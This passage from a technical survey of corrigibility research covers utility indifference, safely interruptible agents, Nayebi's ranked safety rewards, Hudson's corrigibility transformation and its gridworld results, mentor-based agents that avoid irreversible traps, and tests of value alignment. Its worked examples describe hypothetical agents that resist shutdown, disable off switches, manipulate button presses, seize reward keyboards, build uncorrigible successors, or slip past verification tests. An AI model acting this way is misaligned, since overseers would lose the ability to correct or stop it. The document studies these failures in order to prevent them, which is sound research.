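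f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term of f compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, and the second removes whatever it would gain. The expected utility of a is then E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent will not give up any U_N to change the probability of a press. Because f doesn't depend on what the agent does after a press, the agent then follows U_S and shuts down.

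This satisfies the first requirement but fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would lower U_N by 0.01. Even if runaway machines would lower U_S by 1,000, f would rise by 1,000 to compensate, so the agent would not make the machines obey the button.

The agent violates the second and third requirements in a less obvious way. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button implies heads, so it expects 10. The agent acts as if pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. Likewise, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after every piece of bad news, so that people would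 press it.

Soares and colleagues think this might be fixed if the agent estimated what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of conditioning on nobody pressing it. They consider the fourth failure harder to fix because compensation is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but an agent that uses it still acts on false beliefs and can take bad gambles. Designers also have to define U_S carefully, because an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping its cranes at once.

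### Learning as if interruptions never happen

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how interruptions affect an agent that is still learning. In its example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains on half of the trips outside, and someone has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it receives no reward. Ignoring walking time, the average reward for a trip outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

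"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. When someone presses the button, a fixed interruption policy, such as "stop moving", takes over with probability θ. An agent that is always interrupted in the same place can't explore beyond it, so θ has to start below 1 and rise towards 1. One permitted schedule sets θ to 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, so the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, under some such schedule, its own policy approaches the one that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again.

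Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. After each step, both Q-learning and a related algorithm called Sarsa move their estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q(s′, c) over all actions c)

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

If an interruption forces a bad action a′, Sarsa includes it in its estimate, while Q-learning still uses the best action.

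With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a safe action that earns 0.9 per step forever is worth 1.8. Another action earns 1 per step and would be worth 2 without interruptions, but it leads to a state where an interruption can force a move that earns 0. If the interruption happens at least half the time, the second action is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the state where people interrupt it, but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite MDPs where every state is reachable, given enough exploration. Sarsa is also safely interruptible if its update target uses the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

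Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that this works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, but they still treat the interruption mechanism as part of the agent rather than part of the world it models. They also assume that the reward function is correct, so the theorem protects the learning process but does not help anyone fix a bad goal. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include PPO, can be made safe. Scheduled interruptions may need a different solution, since a robot that assumes it will never be interrupted has no reason to put down a heavy box before its nightly shutdown.

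### No preference between longer and shorter runs

For the same shutdown problem, Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between trajectories of different lengths but can still prefer one trajectory to another of the same length. Hudson describes this agent as deciding as though it could not affect how long it will keep running.

Suppose an agent earns 1 if it stops tonight and 10 if it runs until tomorrow. Resisting shutdown reduces either amount by 1 and raises the chance of running until tomorrow from 50% to 90%. An ordinary agent resists, because its expected reward is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if it resists and 5.5 if it doesn't. An agent that uses 50% odds in both cases expects only 4.5 from resisting, so it doesn't resist. Any other fixed odds would lead to the same choice, because resisting lowers the reward by 1 whether the agent stops tonight or tomorrow. Unlike an agent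 that ignores interruptions, this one can still prepare for an early stop.

Hudson objects that very unlikely events can dominate such an agent's decisions. Suppose the agent gives a weight of ½ to running for one day and ½ to running for two, but there is a 99% chance that people will switch it off tonight. One plan earns 5 today and nothing tomorrow, while another earns nothing today and 20 tomorrow. Their true expected values are 5 and 0.2, but the agent calculates 5 and 10 and chooses the second. A designer could set the weights close to the real odds, but would have to do so separately for each situation. If the agent could revise the weights to reflect its own actions, it would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

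### Five ranked components

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to meet all five requirements by giving the agent an explicit reward for deferring. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy them in every POMDP that includes harmful states that the reward function wrongly values, an off action, and an action that replaces all later rewards with a large constant. Its author, Aran Nayebi, therefore splits the reward into five components. The weights in the table are illustrative.

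| Component | What it measures | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | −1 to 1 | 500 |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 300 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | −1 to 1 | 200 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other quantities, such as the power supply | −1 to 0 | 100 |
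| Task | Ordinary usefulness | −10 to 10 | 1 |

An example with only deference and the task shows how the weights work. The agent has a project worth 10, but the human would wrongly veto it, leaving a task reward of 0. If deference has a weight of 4, acting earns −4 + 10 = 6 and waiting earns 4, so the agent acts. If the weight is 6, acting earns 4 and waiting earns 6, so it waits. Task rewards for two outcomes differ by at most 20, so with any weight above 10 the agent waits regardless of the project.

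With all five components, the deference weight also has to outweigh anything the agent could gain on truthfulness and impact. With the weights in the table, the worst possible result of waiting is 500 − 200 − 100 − 10 = 190, and the best possible result of acting is −500 + 200 + 10 = −290. In general, let α₁ to α₅ be the weights in order, B the largest possible task reward and c the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. Besides the ranking itself, the theorem requires three gaps:

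α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

By the one-round theorem, every optimal policy then waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and, subject to all that, does its task as well as possible. The proof replaces the unapproved actions in any policy with waiting and shows that the total increases. The same argument covers lies and avoidable impact. Switch access needs no separate gap because waiting never disables the switch.

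The result holds regardless of what the human and the agent know or how often the human errs, so this agent would defer even to the toddler in the self-driving car. Nayebi proves that corrigibility alone doesn't make an agent beneficial. For example, if an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent takes the action, even though shutting down would be better. To guarantee a benefit, the human has to switch the agent off whenever its proposal is expected to be worse than shutdown, and shutdown must not be harmful on average.

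The theorem is useful because it proves that the components don't interfere with one another. One could object that it otherwise assumes its conclusion, since an agent that earns the most by waiting will obviously wait. The impossibility result also seems to rule out a weighted sum, which is still a single number. The version published in 2026 argues that the gaps make safety dominate the task, but the one-round game also helps by leaving out the action that replaces all rewards with a larger constant.

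### Errors and longer games

A real agent would have to learn the components and would plan imperfectly. Suppose its estimate of the total reward is off by at most ε_model on every history, and its policy falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl. Then the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has avoidable impact is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three gaps. In the example they are 480, 280 and 30. If planning is perfect and each component has an error of 0.001, the bound is 17%. With errors of 0.01 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Scaling up the four safety weights together can't bring the 17% below about 11%, because this also scales up their errors. The paper's abstract describes the components as learned to a given *mean-squared* error, but the theorem needs a small error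 on every history. That is much harder to achieve.

The multi-step theorem sums discounted rewards over T rounds. It assumes that the agent copies all five components into any agent it creates, which satisfies the requirement about new agents. It also requires each Δ to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest total reward possible in a round, because one changed move could affect every later round. An appendix gives ⅓ as the upper limit on γ for suitable weights to exist, but the limit is lower. The impact margin Δ₃ is at most α₄, and M is more than 4α₄ because the other three safety weights are larger than α₄. So γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent gives little weight to rewards after the current round.

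For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But if each round's total must lie between −K and K, waiting gains at most 2K now and could lose up to 2Kγ/(1 − γ) later. For any K, this maximum loss is at least as large as the maximum gain when γ ≥ ½.

An agent that looks further ahead can have a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose γ = 0.9, the human is about to switch the agent off, and the agent will earn nothing once it is off. Leaving aside the task reward, waiting earns 500 + 200 = 700 once. Disabling the switch permanently earns about −700 now and then 700 in every later round, and those later rewards have a total discounted value of 6,300. The agent would therefore override the human once to collect the rewards for deferring to her later. It would have no such incentive if it judged the safety components one round at a time.

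Small errors are also a bigger problem in longer games. The bound on failure multiplies them by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the multiplier is about 1.1 billion.

### Checking an agent and measuring its components

An attacker might rewrite the five components, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check the resulting agent. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. An agent could run an arbitrary program and misbehave only if that program finishes. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which is the halting problem and which no program can solve.

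The problem becomes manageable if the checker examines only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi argues that a randomised test can then certify safety in polynomial time and reveal nothing but its verdict. However, the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated rate of misbehaviour is below ¼. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass, although the theorem defines safety as zero probability of misbehaviour.

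The designer also has to define and measure the components. The 2025 version suggests using factual-accuracy tests for truthfulness and ordinary human feedback for the task. The 2026 version says the framework is not ready to apply to current language models and recommends it as a guide to what developers should learn to estimate. It also corrects the baseline for switch access and impact. The 2025 version compared the agent's effect with a world frozen in place, so it could blame the agent when a person happened to walk away from the switch. The 2026 version instead uses what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in that step.

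The 2026 version relies on the impact component to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Misleading statements whose effects people can undo remain a problem.

### Letting the agent refuse, and rewarding it for accepting

Hudson builds short-sightedness into the reward. His corrigibility transformation takes a goal, meaning a reward function and a discount factor, and constructs a new goal under which the agent accepts updates. Shutdown counts as an update that changes the agent's goal to doing nothing.

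The first step seems perverse, because it gives the agent the power to refuse any update for free. Every action now has two parts, an ordinary action a and a choice to accept or refuse. Let Q(s, a, refuse) be the value, under the original goal, of taking a now, refusing any update that arrives with it and pursuing the original goal afterwards. The new reward is

R′(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

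R′(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ, for some small positive δ

The new discount factor is zero, and the agent receives the predicted value of the whole future immediately, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal. Its ordinary actions can still be far-sighted because that prediction includes their long-term effects.

Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch costs 1, and the human is about to press it. With δ = 0.5, the payoffs are:

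| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept shutdown | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

Because the agent can refuse shutdown for free, unplugging is a waste, and the bonus then makes the agent accept shutdown. The agent also has no reason to build the arm that pressed the button on tails. If it refused the shutdown, tails would still be worth 0, so the expected value would stay at 5 even with the arm.

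Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible in the sense that its optimal actions would be the same if updates could never take effect. Until someone sends an update, the agent also does as well on the original goal as before. The theorem assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival and that the world doesn't respond to the agent's goal in other ways. If the agent must learn Q, errors in its estimate don't weaken its preference for accepting updates, because the same estimate appears in both lines of the formula.

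Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, a path to a reward of 32 crosses a tile that sends a legitimate shutdown signal 90% of the time, and the agent can press a button to disable the tile. Another tile sends illegitimate shutdown signals, and the agent should disable that tile. The table gives results over 64 training runs with the second tile already disabled.

| Agent | Disabled the legitimate tile | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown |
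|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 86% | 8% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 0% | 83% | 9% |
| Unable to refuse | 80% | 0% | 2% |
| Transformed | 0% | 0% | 92% |

The agent that couldn't refuse shutdown usually disabled the shutdown signal instead, which shows why it matters that agents can refuse without penalty. The comparison with the agent offered a large reward for shutting down is less informative, because all the agents first practised mostly refusing. That agent never learned to seek shutdown, though doing so would have earned it more reward.

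In the second gridworld, an agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted the update in 98% of episodes and the standard agent in 5%. An agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit and picked about a third fewer ripe fruits than the standard agent. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but less well where it was scarce.

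Under the theorem, the agent has no reason to *protect* the update channel. It will cut the switch's cable if that is part of the quickest route to its goal, as an agent with utility indifference would. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and recommends designing the channel so that the agent would lose something by disrupting it.

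Hudson adds a penalty for creating new agents that aren't corrigible, and extends the free refusal to cover updates to all the agent's descendants. This requires a list of the actions that create such agents. A large penalty gives the agent a strong incentive to find an action that the list leaves out.

The designer also decides which signals count as legitimate. Correction depends on someone noticing the problem and knowing what to change. Hudson points out that a corrigible agent can do permanent damage before the update arrives, and that society may come to depend so heavily on AI systems that switching them off would do more harm than leaving them on.

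## Agents that ask a mentor before risking irreversible harm

An agent that acts without pausing may do permanent harm before anyone can correct it. The robot in the off-switch game pauses because it is unsure what its owner wants. Other theorists have designed agents that pause because they are unsure what an action will do, and that hand risky decisions to a *mentor*, a human or policy that the designers trust.

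### Traps

Most algorithms with vanishing regret try everything and keep what works. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a two-state world to show why this fails when some mistakes are permanent. For example, a vacuum robot on a landing might have two routes. Route A keeps it on the landing and earns 1 per step. Route B sends it down the stairs, where it breaks and earns 0 forever. The bottom of the stairs is a *trap*, a state in which the lost reward can never be recovered. In another house, the routes are swapped.

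The robot can't tell which house it is in before its first move. If it takes route A first with probability p, it breaks with probability 1 − p in the first house and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one house it breaks at least half the time. Its expected regret there is about half a point per step, however long it runs, and no learning algorithm can avoid this.

Standard guarantees avoid the problem of irreversible harm by assumption. Some rule out traps, as the theorem on decoupled feedback did by assuming the agent can travel between any two states. Others assume the agent is reset at intervals. A less obvious method is to compare the agent with the best policy starting from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent in a trap then counts as successful,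 because no policy could do better there.

### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how an advisor behaves. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state takes the best long-term action with a probability of more than some ε. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random, according to its belief, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
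2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under *every* hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates, and the advisor chooses.
3. It updates its belief from what happens and what the advisor does, and strikes off any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

Suppose the landing has a third route, C, which is safe but cleans badly. The advisor takes C nine times out of ten and otherwise takes whichever of A and B is the good route. The robot wants to take A under one hypothesis and B under the other. Neither passes the check, so it delegates. The robot learns nothing when the advisor takes C, but it learns which house it is in the first time the advisor takes A or B, which happens after ten delegations on average. From then on the robot always takes the good route, so it does better than its advisor.

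The number of delegations stays small because the agent delegates only when its hypotheses make different predictions about what the advisor might do. Each delegation therefore has a minimum expected information gain, and the agent has only a limited amount to learn. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. Kosoy proves that total regret grows roughly as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and ten delegations.

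But the regret bound has large constants. With 100 hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, it is no better than the worst possible regret until the horizon exceeds about 55 trillion steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. Ruling out unlikely hypotheses is also a calculated risk, because an agent that rules out the true one can walk into a trap.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

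Kosoy's proof covers finitely many hypotheses about a world with finitely many states. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop both limits. Their agent's list of world-models can be infinite, as long as it includes the true world, and the future in a model can depend on the whole past.

The agent ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the best expected reward under the *worst* of these models. Suppose a robot has never entered the workshop. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1, it believes:

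| World-model | Probability | Value of staying out | Value of going in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop is an ordinary room | 94% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Going in ends all reward forever | 6% | 0.6 | 0 |

If β = 0.9, the robot considers only the ordinary model and goes in. If β = 0.95, it considers both models, so the worst-case value of going in is 0 and it stays out.

On its own, the agent would never find out what the workshop is like, so it sometimes asks the mentor to choose an action. To decide when to ask, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It asks the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

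Suppose the robot thinks the mentor is equally likely to go in or stay out, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The robot can ask only if it draws the ordinary model and a mentor who goes in. The margin must then be below 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which has a 15% chance. So the robot asks with probability 0.94 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 7% per step. If the mentor goes in and the rewards continue, this refutes the gloomy model, and the robot can go in by itself from then on. If the mentor keeps staying out, the robot comes to expect this and asks less often.

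Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They give no rates for either. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

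(1 − β) / (c × w)

The prior probability of the true world is w, and c × w is the prior probability of a double that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward from then on, like the gloomy model of the workshop. Until E happens the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. If β is high enough, the double stays among the models the agent uses to compute the worst case. Every plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent must do something else or ask the mentor. Misleading evidence could lower both probabilities, but the chance that the true world's probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k, which gives the bound.

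Designers don't have to describe E or even have thought of it, but the β they should choose depends on how complicated E is. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping the probability below 1% requires β to be at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with more confidence in the true world.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm goes through every possible future up to the point where discounting makes the rest negligible. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 44 steps. If each step has two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, the algorithm has to consider 8⁴⁴ futures, or about 5 × 10³⁹, for each decision. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

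### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar results from an agent that simply maximises expected reward. Its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new could gain it little but lose it a lot. If it assigns probability q to a new situation bringing −L forever, the value it predicts is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value is −1 or lower. With L = 999, q = 0.2% is enough to trigger this.

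The agent also follows a mentor for a while at random times, which become rarer, to learn from it. It can have several mentors, and it matches or beats the best of them on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, or 10,000 in a million, ignoring constants. Its safety theorem guarantees, with no probability of failure, that the agent never causes E until a mentor has, provided L is at least 2^(K + C). Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant.

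L therefore doubles with each extra bit in E's description, and the agent may need more help as L grows. With L = 999, γ = 0.9 and a prior of 1/1,000 on the true world, the bound on the expected number of safety handovers is about 69,000. For a 20-bit event, the bound is over 70 million, even if C is zero.

No computer can run this agent exactly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives a condition under which an agent with a learned predictor would make the same decisions about deferring. If the predictor's probability for every event is within b of the ideal agent's, then, ignoring planning errors, the two agents agree whenever the ideal agent's predicted value is more than (L + 1)b from the threshold. With L = 999, the predicted value can exceed the threshold of −1 by at most 2, so the result can't guarantee that they agree on any decision to act without the mentor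 unless b is below 0.002. A more cautious agent needs a more accurate predictor.

### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian inference. In its model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the *product* of the payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Vanishing average regret is too weak a goal, because an agent with a 1 in 10,000 risk per round has a 63% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 rounds. Instead, the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, has to approach zero.

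The agent never sees the payoffs, only the mentor's answers to its questions. To use an answer more than once, it relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. If the mentor's action in case s′ is applied to case s, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice in s by at most

L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is now a constant that the agent doesn't need to know.

Suppose an agent reads X-rays and must recommend either a biopsy or leaving a spot alone. It will see 10,000 patients, with spots from 0 to 10 mm, and the mentor has already left a 3 mm spot alone and ordered a biopsy for a 7 mm one. For each patient, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar case in which the mentor chose *that same action*, and asks for help if the two cases differ by more than a threshold. With one feature, here the size of the spot, the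 2025 version of the algorithm sets the threshold at 1/√T of the 10 mm range, where T is the number of patients. That is 0.1 mm.

| New spot | Proposed action | Nearest case with that action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.05 mm | Leave alone | 0.05 mm away | Act |
| 3.05 mm | Biopsy | 3.95 mm away | Ask |
| 5 mm | Biopsy | 2 mm away | Ask |

The agent also asks about 1,000 questions at random times to train the learning algorithm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm then disagrees with the mentor about ten times without the agent noticing. Each mistake adds at most 0.01L of risk, because the mentor chose the same action in a case within 0.01 of the current one, so the total is at most about 0.1L. In general, the extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/4) and the number of questions grows as T^(3/4), so the share of cases in which the agent asks also approaches zero.

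The extra risk shrinks much more slowly when cases have many features. With n features, it shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. For n = 10, this factor reaches 0.1 only after 10²² rounds.

Besides similarity, these results need some limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that without one, any agent that asks questions in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of cases into many small sections and picks the safe action in each by a coin toss. With a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 of them leave less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of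 avoiding catastrophe.

The positive theorem therefore requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. One example is the class of rules that order a biopsy above some fixed size, provided that the cases don't cluster too tightly around the cut-off. Although the method avoids Bayesian inference, it still takes a lot of computation, because the 2024 algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a representative sample of the class. In the X-ray example, that is up to about 19,000 policies for a class with one cut-off, and up to 6 × 10⁴² for a class whose VC dimension, the standard measure of complexity, is 10.

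### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing else. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets, and the 2025 sequel proves that it can. Its agent has sublinear regret against the mentor and asks a sublinear number of questions, even with infinitely many states. Regret here compares the agent's reward over its whole run with the mentor's from the same starting state, so a robot at the bottom of the stairs keeps accumulating regret.

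The algorithm for avoiding catastrophe works here without changes. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose the payoffs after the fact to represent certain transition probabilities in the MDP. They split the agent's regret into a part from reaching worse states than the mentor and a part from acting worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches, and bound both.

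They criticise Kosoy's setting because an agent with finitely many states could eventually ask about every one, whereas a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice. Their own method depends on a good measure of similarity. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 2.99 and 3.01 mm would be close in size but not in risk. They answer that a better encoding would place such cases far apart, and that the agent needs only a detector for unfamiliar cases, not the encoding itself. But the detector would have to respond to the differences that matter, and the agent may not know what those are in a new domain.

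### What the mentor has to be

| Method | Required of the mentor | Performance guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | Approaches the best possible |
| Cohen and Hutter | Has a policy on the agent's list, and never causes the bad event | At least the mentor's |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | No mentor ever causes the bad event | At least the best mentor's, on nearly all steps |
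| Plaut and colleagues | Has a fixed, learnable policy that carries over to similar cases | Approaches the mentor's |

These mentors have an easier job than an overseer who must block every dangerous action, because Cohen and Hutter's agent only requires them to be very unlikely to carry out a disastrous plan by accident. A person may meet that requirement even if they would fail to recognise a complicated plan that ends in disaster.

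These results use the mentor's conduct as a stand-in for human values. If the mentor routinely does some harm, that harm has a precedent, and the safety theorems don't stop the agent from doing the same. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but then guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as good as the mentor. They suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, perhaps nobody should use AI for it.

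A good mentor also limits what the agent can safely achieve. The agent can improve on the mentor by choosing better among things the mentor already does. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns ½. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could also beat people by exploiting patterns they overlook, if the evidence makes those patterns 99% certain. But the safety theorem may require far more pessimism, as in the example with β = 99.99999%, and few useful patterns are that certain.

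Achievements that no mentor could manage are a harder case. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it would treat the first cure for a disease like the first catastrophe. They suggest more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that these are safe. That would require proving by other means that a capable policy is safe, which is the problem the mentor was supposed to solve.

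Pessimism may offer some protection against a flawed reward signal. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward is the operators' satisfaction or the number they type on a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would rate seizing the keyboard no higher than the operators' satisfaction with that outcome, which would be low. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say that this kind of reassurance needs more rigour.

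The mentor must also stay safe in situations the agent has created. A person who would never start a dangerous project might still have to take over one that the agent has half finished, and Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study whether mentors can remain safe when they take over after other policies have acted. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

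## How much communication and testing alignment requires

How much testing it takes to check that a robot is aligned depends on what the tester already knows about the robot and what she can ask it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a kind of driving test for robots, a short list of questions that any robot can answer but only an aligned robot will answer correctly.

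### A driving test for robots

They call a policy π′ *ε-value aligned* if, from every state s,

V*(s) − V(π′, s) ≤ ε

V(π′, s) is the policy's value at s under the human's reward function R, and V*(s) is the highest value any policy could have at s. If ε is 0, the alignment is exact.

Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. For example, a robot that waits on a clean floor 99% of the time and dumps dirt the other 1% has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing a hundred checks in a row. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it maximises some reward function R′ exactly, so a few answers can reveal how it will act everywhere.

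R′ doesn't have to equal R, since many rewards lead to the same behaviour. It only needs every policy optimal for R′ to be optimal for R too, and the rewards with this property form the *aligned reward set*. The set that inverse reinforcement learning finds is slightly too large, because it includes the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour. In the vacuum world, fitting the owner's behaviour required only R(clean) ≥ R(dirty), but alignment requires R′(clean) > R′(dirty), which the tester can check with one question.

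For larger worlds, Brown and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of k known features. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted features that the robot would expect to collect by taking action a in state s and then following the human's best policy. The robot's weights w′ must satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every optimal action a and every worse action b. Many of these inequalities are redundant, and a linear programme removes them. The tester does this once and can then test any number of robots. A robot that can report its weights needs to answer only one question, and one that can report the reward of individual states needs at most k. If the robot can only compare trajectories, each comparison checks one inequality. In an island gridworld with 50 for the goal, −1 for each land cell and −50 for water, two comparisons are enough. One checks that the robot would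 rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the other that it would rather cross land than water.

The proof has a gap when the human is indifferent between two actions. Suppose juice is worth 2 to the owner, and coffee and tea are worth 1 each. To the robot, juice is worth 2, coffee 3 and tea 0. It can fetch juice or go to a cupboard that holds the coffee and tea. If the tester's calculation assumes a random choice at the cupboard, going there is worth 1.5 to the robot, which is less than juice, so the robot passes the test. But the robot would choose coffee there, so it goes to the cupboard, and the owner gets coffee instead of the juice they prefer. The proof works if the human has a single best action in every state.

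### Robots that are harder to question

When the tester can see only actions, Brown and colleagues use rules of thumb to decide which states to ask about. They compared these rules with the exact tests, using random grids and robots with randomly drawn rewards.

| What the tester asks for | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward weights | One | Perfect |
| Comparisons of trajectories | Few | Perfect |
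| Actions in the states behind the inequalities | Few | High, but some misaligned robots pass |
| Actions along paths chosen to teach the reward | More | Nearly perfect |
| Actions in states where mistakes are costly | Most, and more on larger grids | Depends on the threshold for "costly" |

In Brown and colleagues' driving simulator experiment, the tester has only the human's preferences between pairs of trajectories, not the human's reward function. They inferred a reward function from these preferences and reused some of the comparisons as the test. They dropped any comparison where the estimated values of the two trajectories differed by less than ε, because an acceptable robot might get it wrong.

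With a simulated human, the best tests correctly predicted whether each robot would agree with the human on a much longer list of comparisons. One of these tests needed only six of the 100 questions the human had answered. A short questionnaire can thus replace a long one, but neither shows that the robot drives well.

In a pilot with real preferences, which the researchers supplied, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had tried to make about half the robots aligned, so guessing would have scored roughly 50%. They counted a robot as aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores states that a sensible driver seldom reaches.

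### Two worlds that test every other

Each of these tests covers one environment. If the tester can build artificial environments and see the robot's whole policy in each, two of them are enough to check a rational robot in every environment with the same states and rewards.

Both reward functions are rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In each test world, a robot in any other state s can stay there forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst otherwise. With m = ε(1 − γ)/2, α is R(s) − m in the first world, so the robot should stay, and R(s) + m in the second, so it should gamble.

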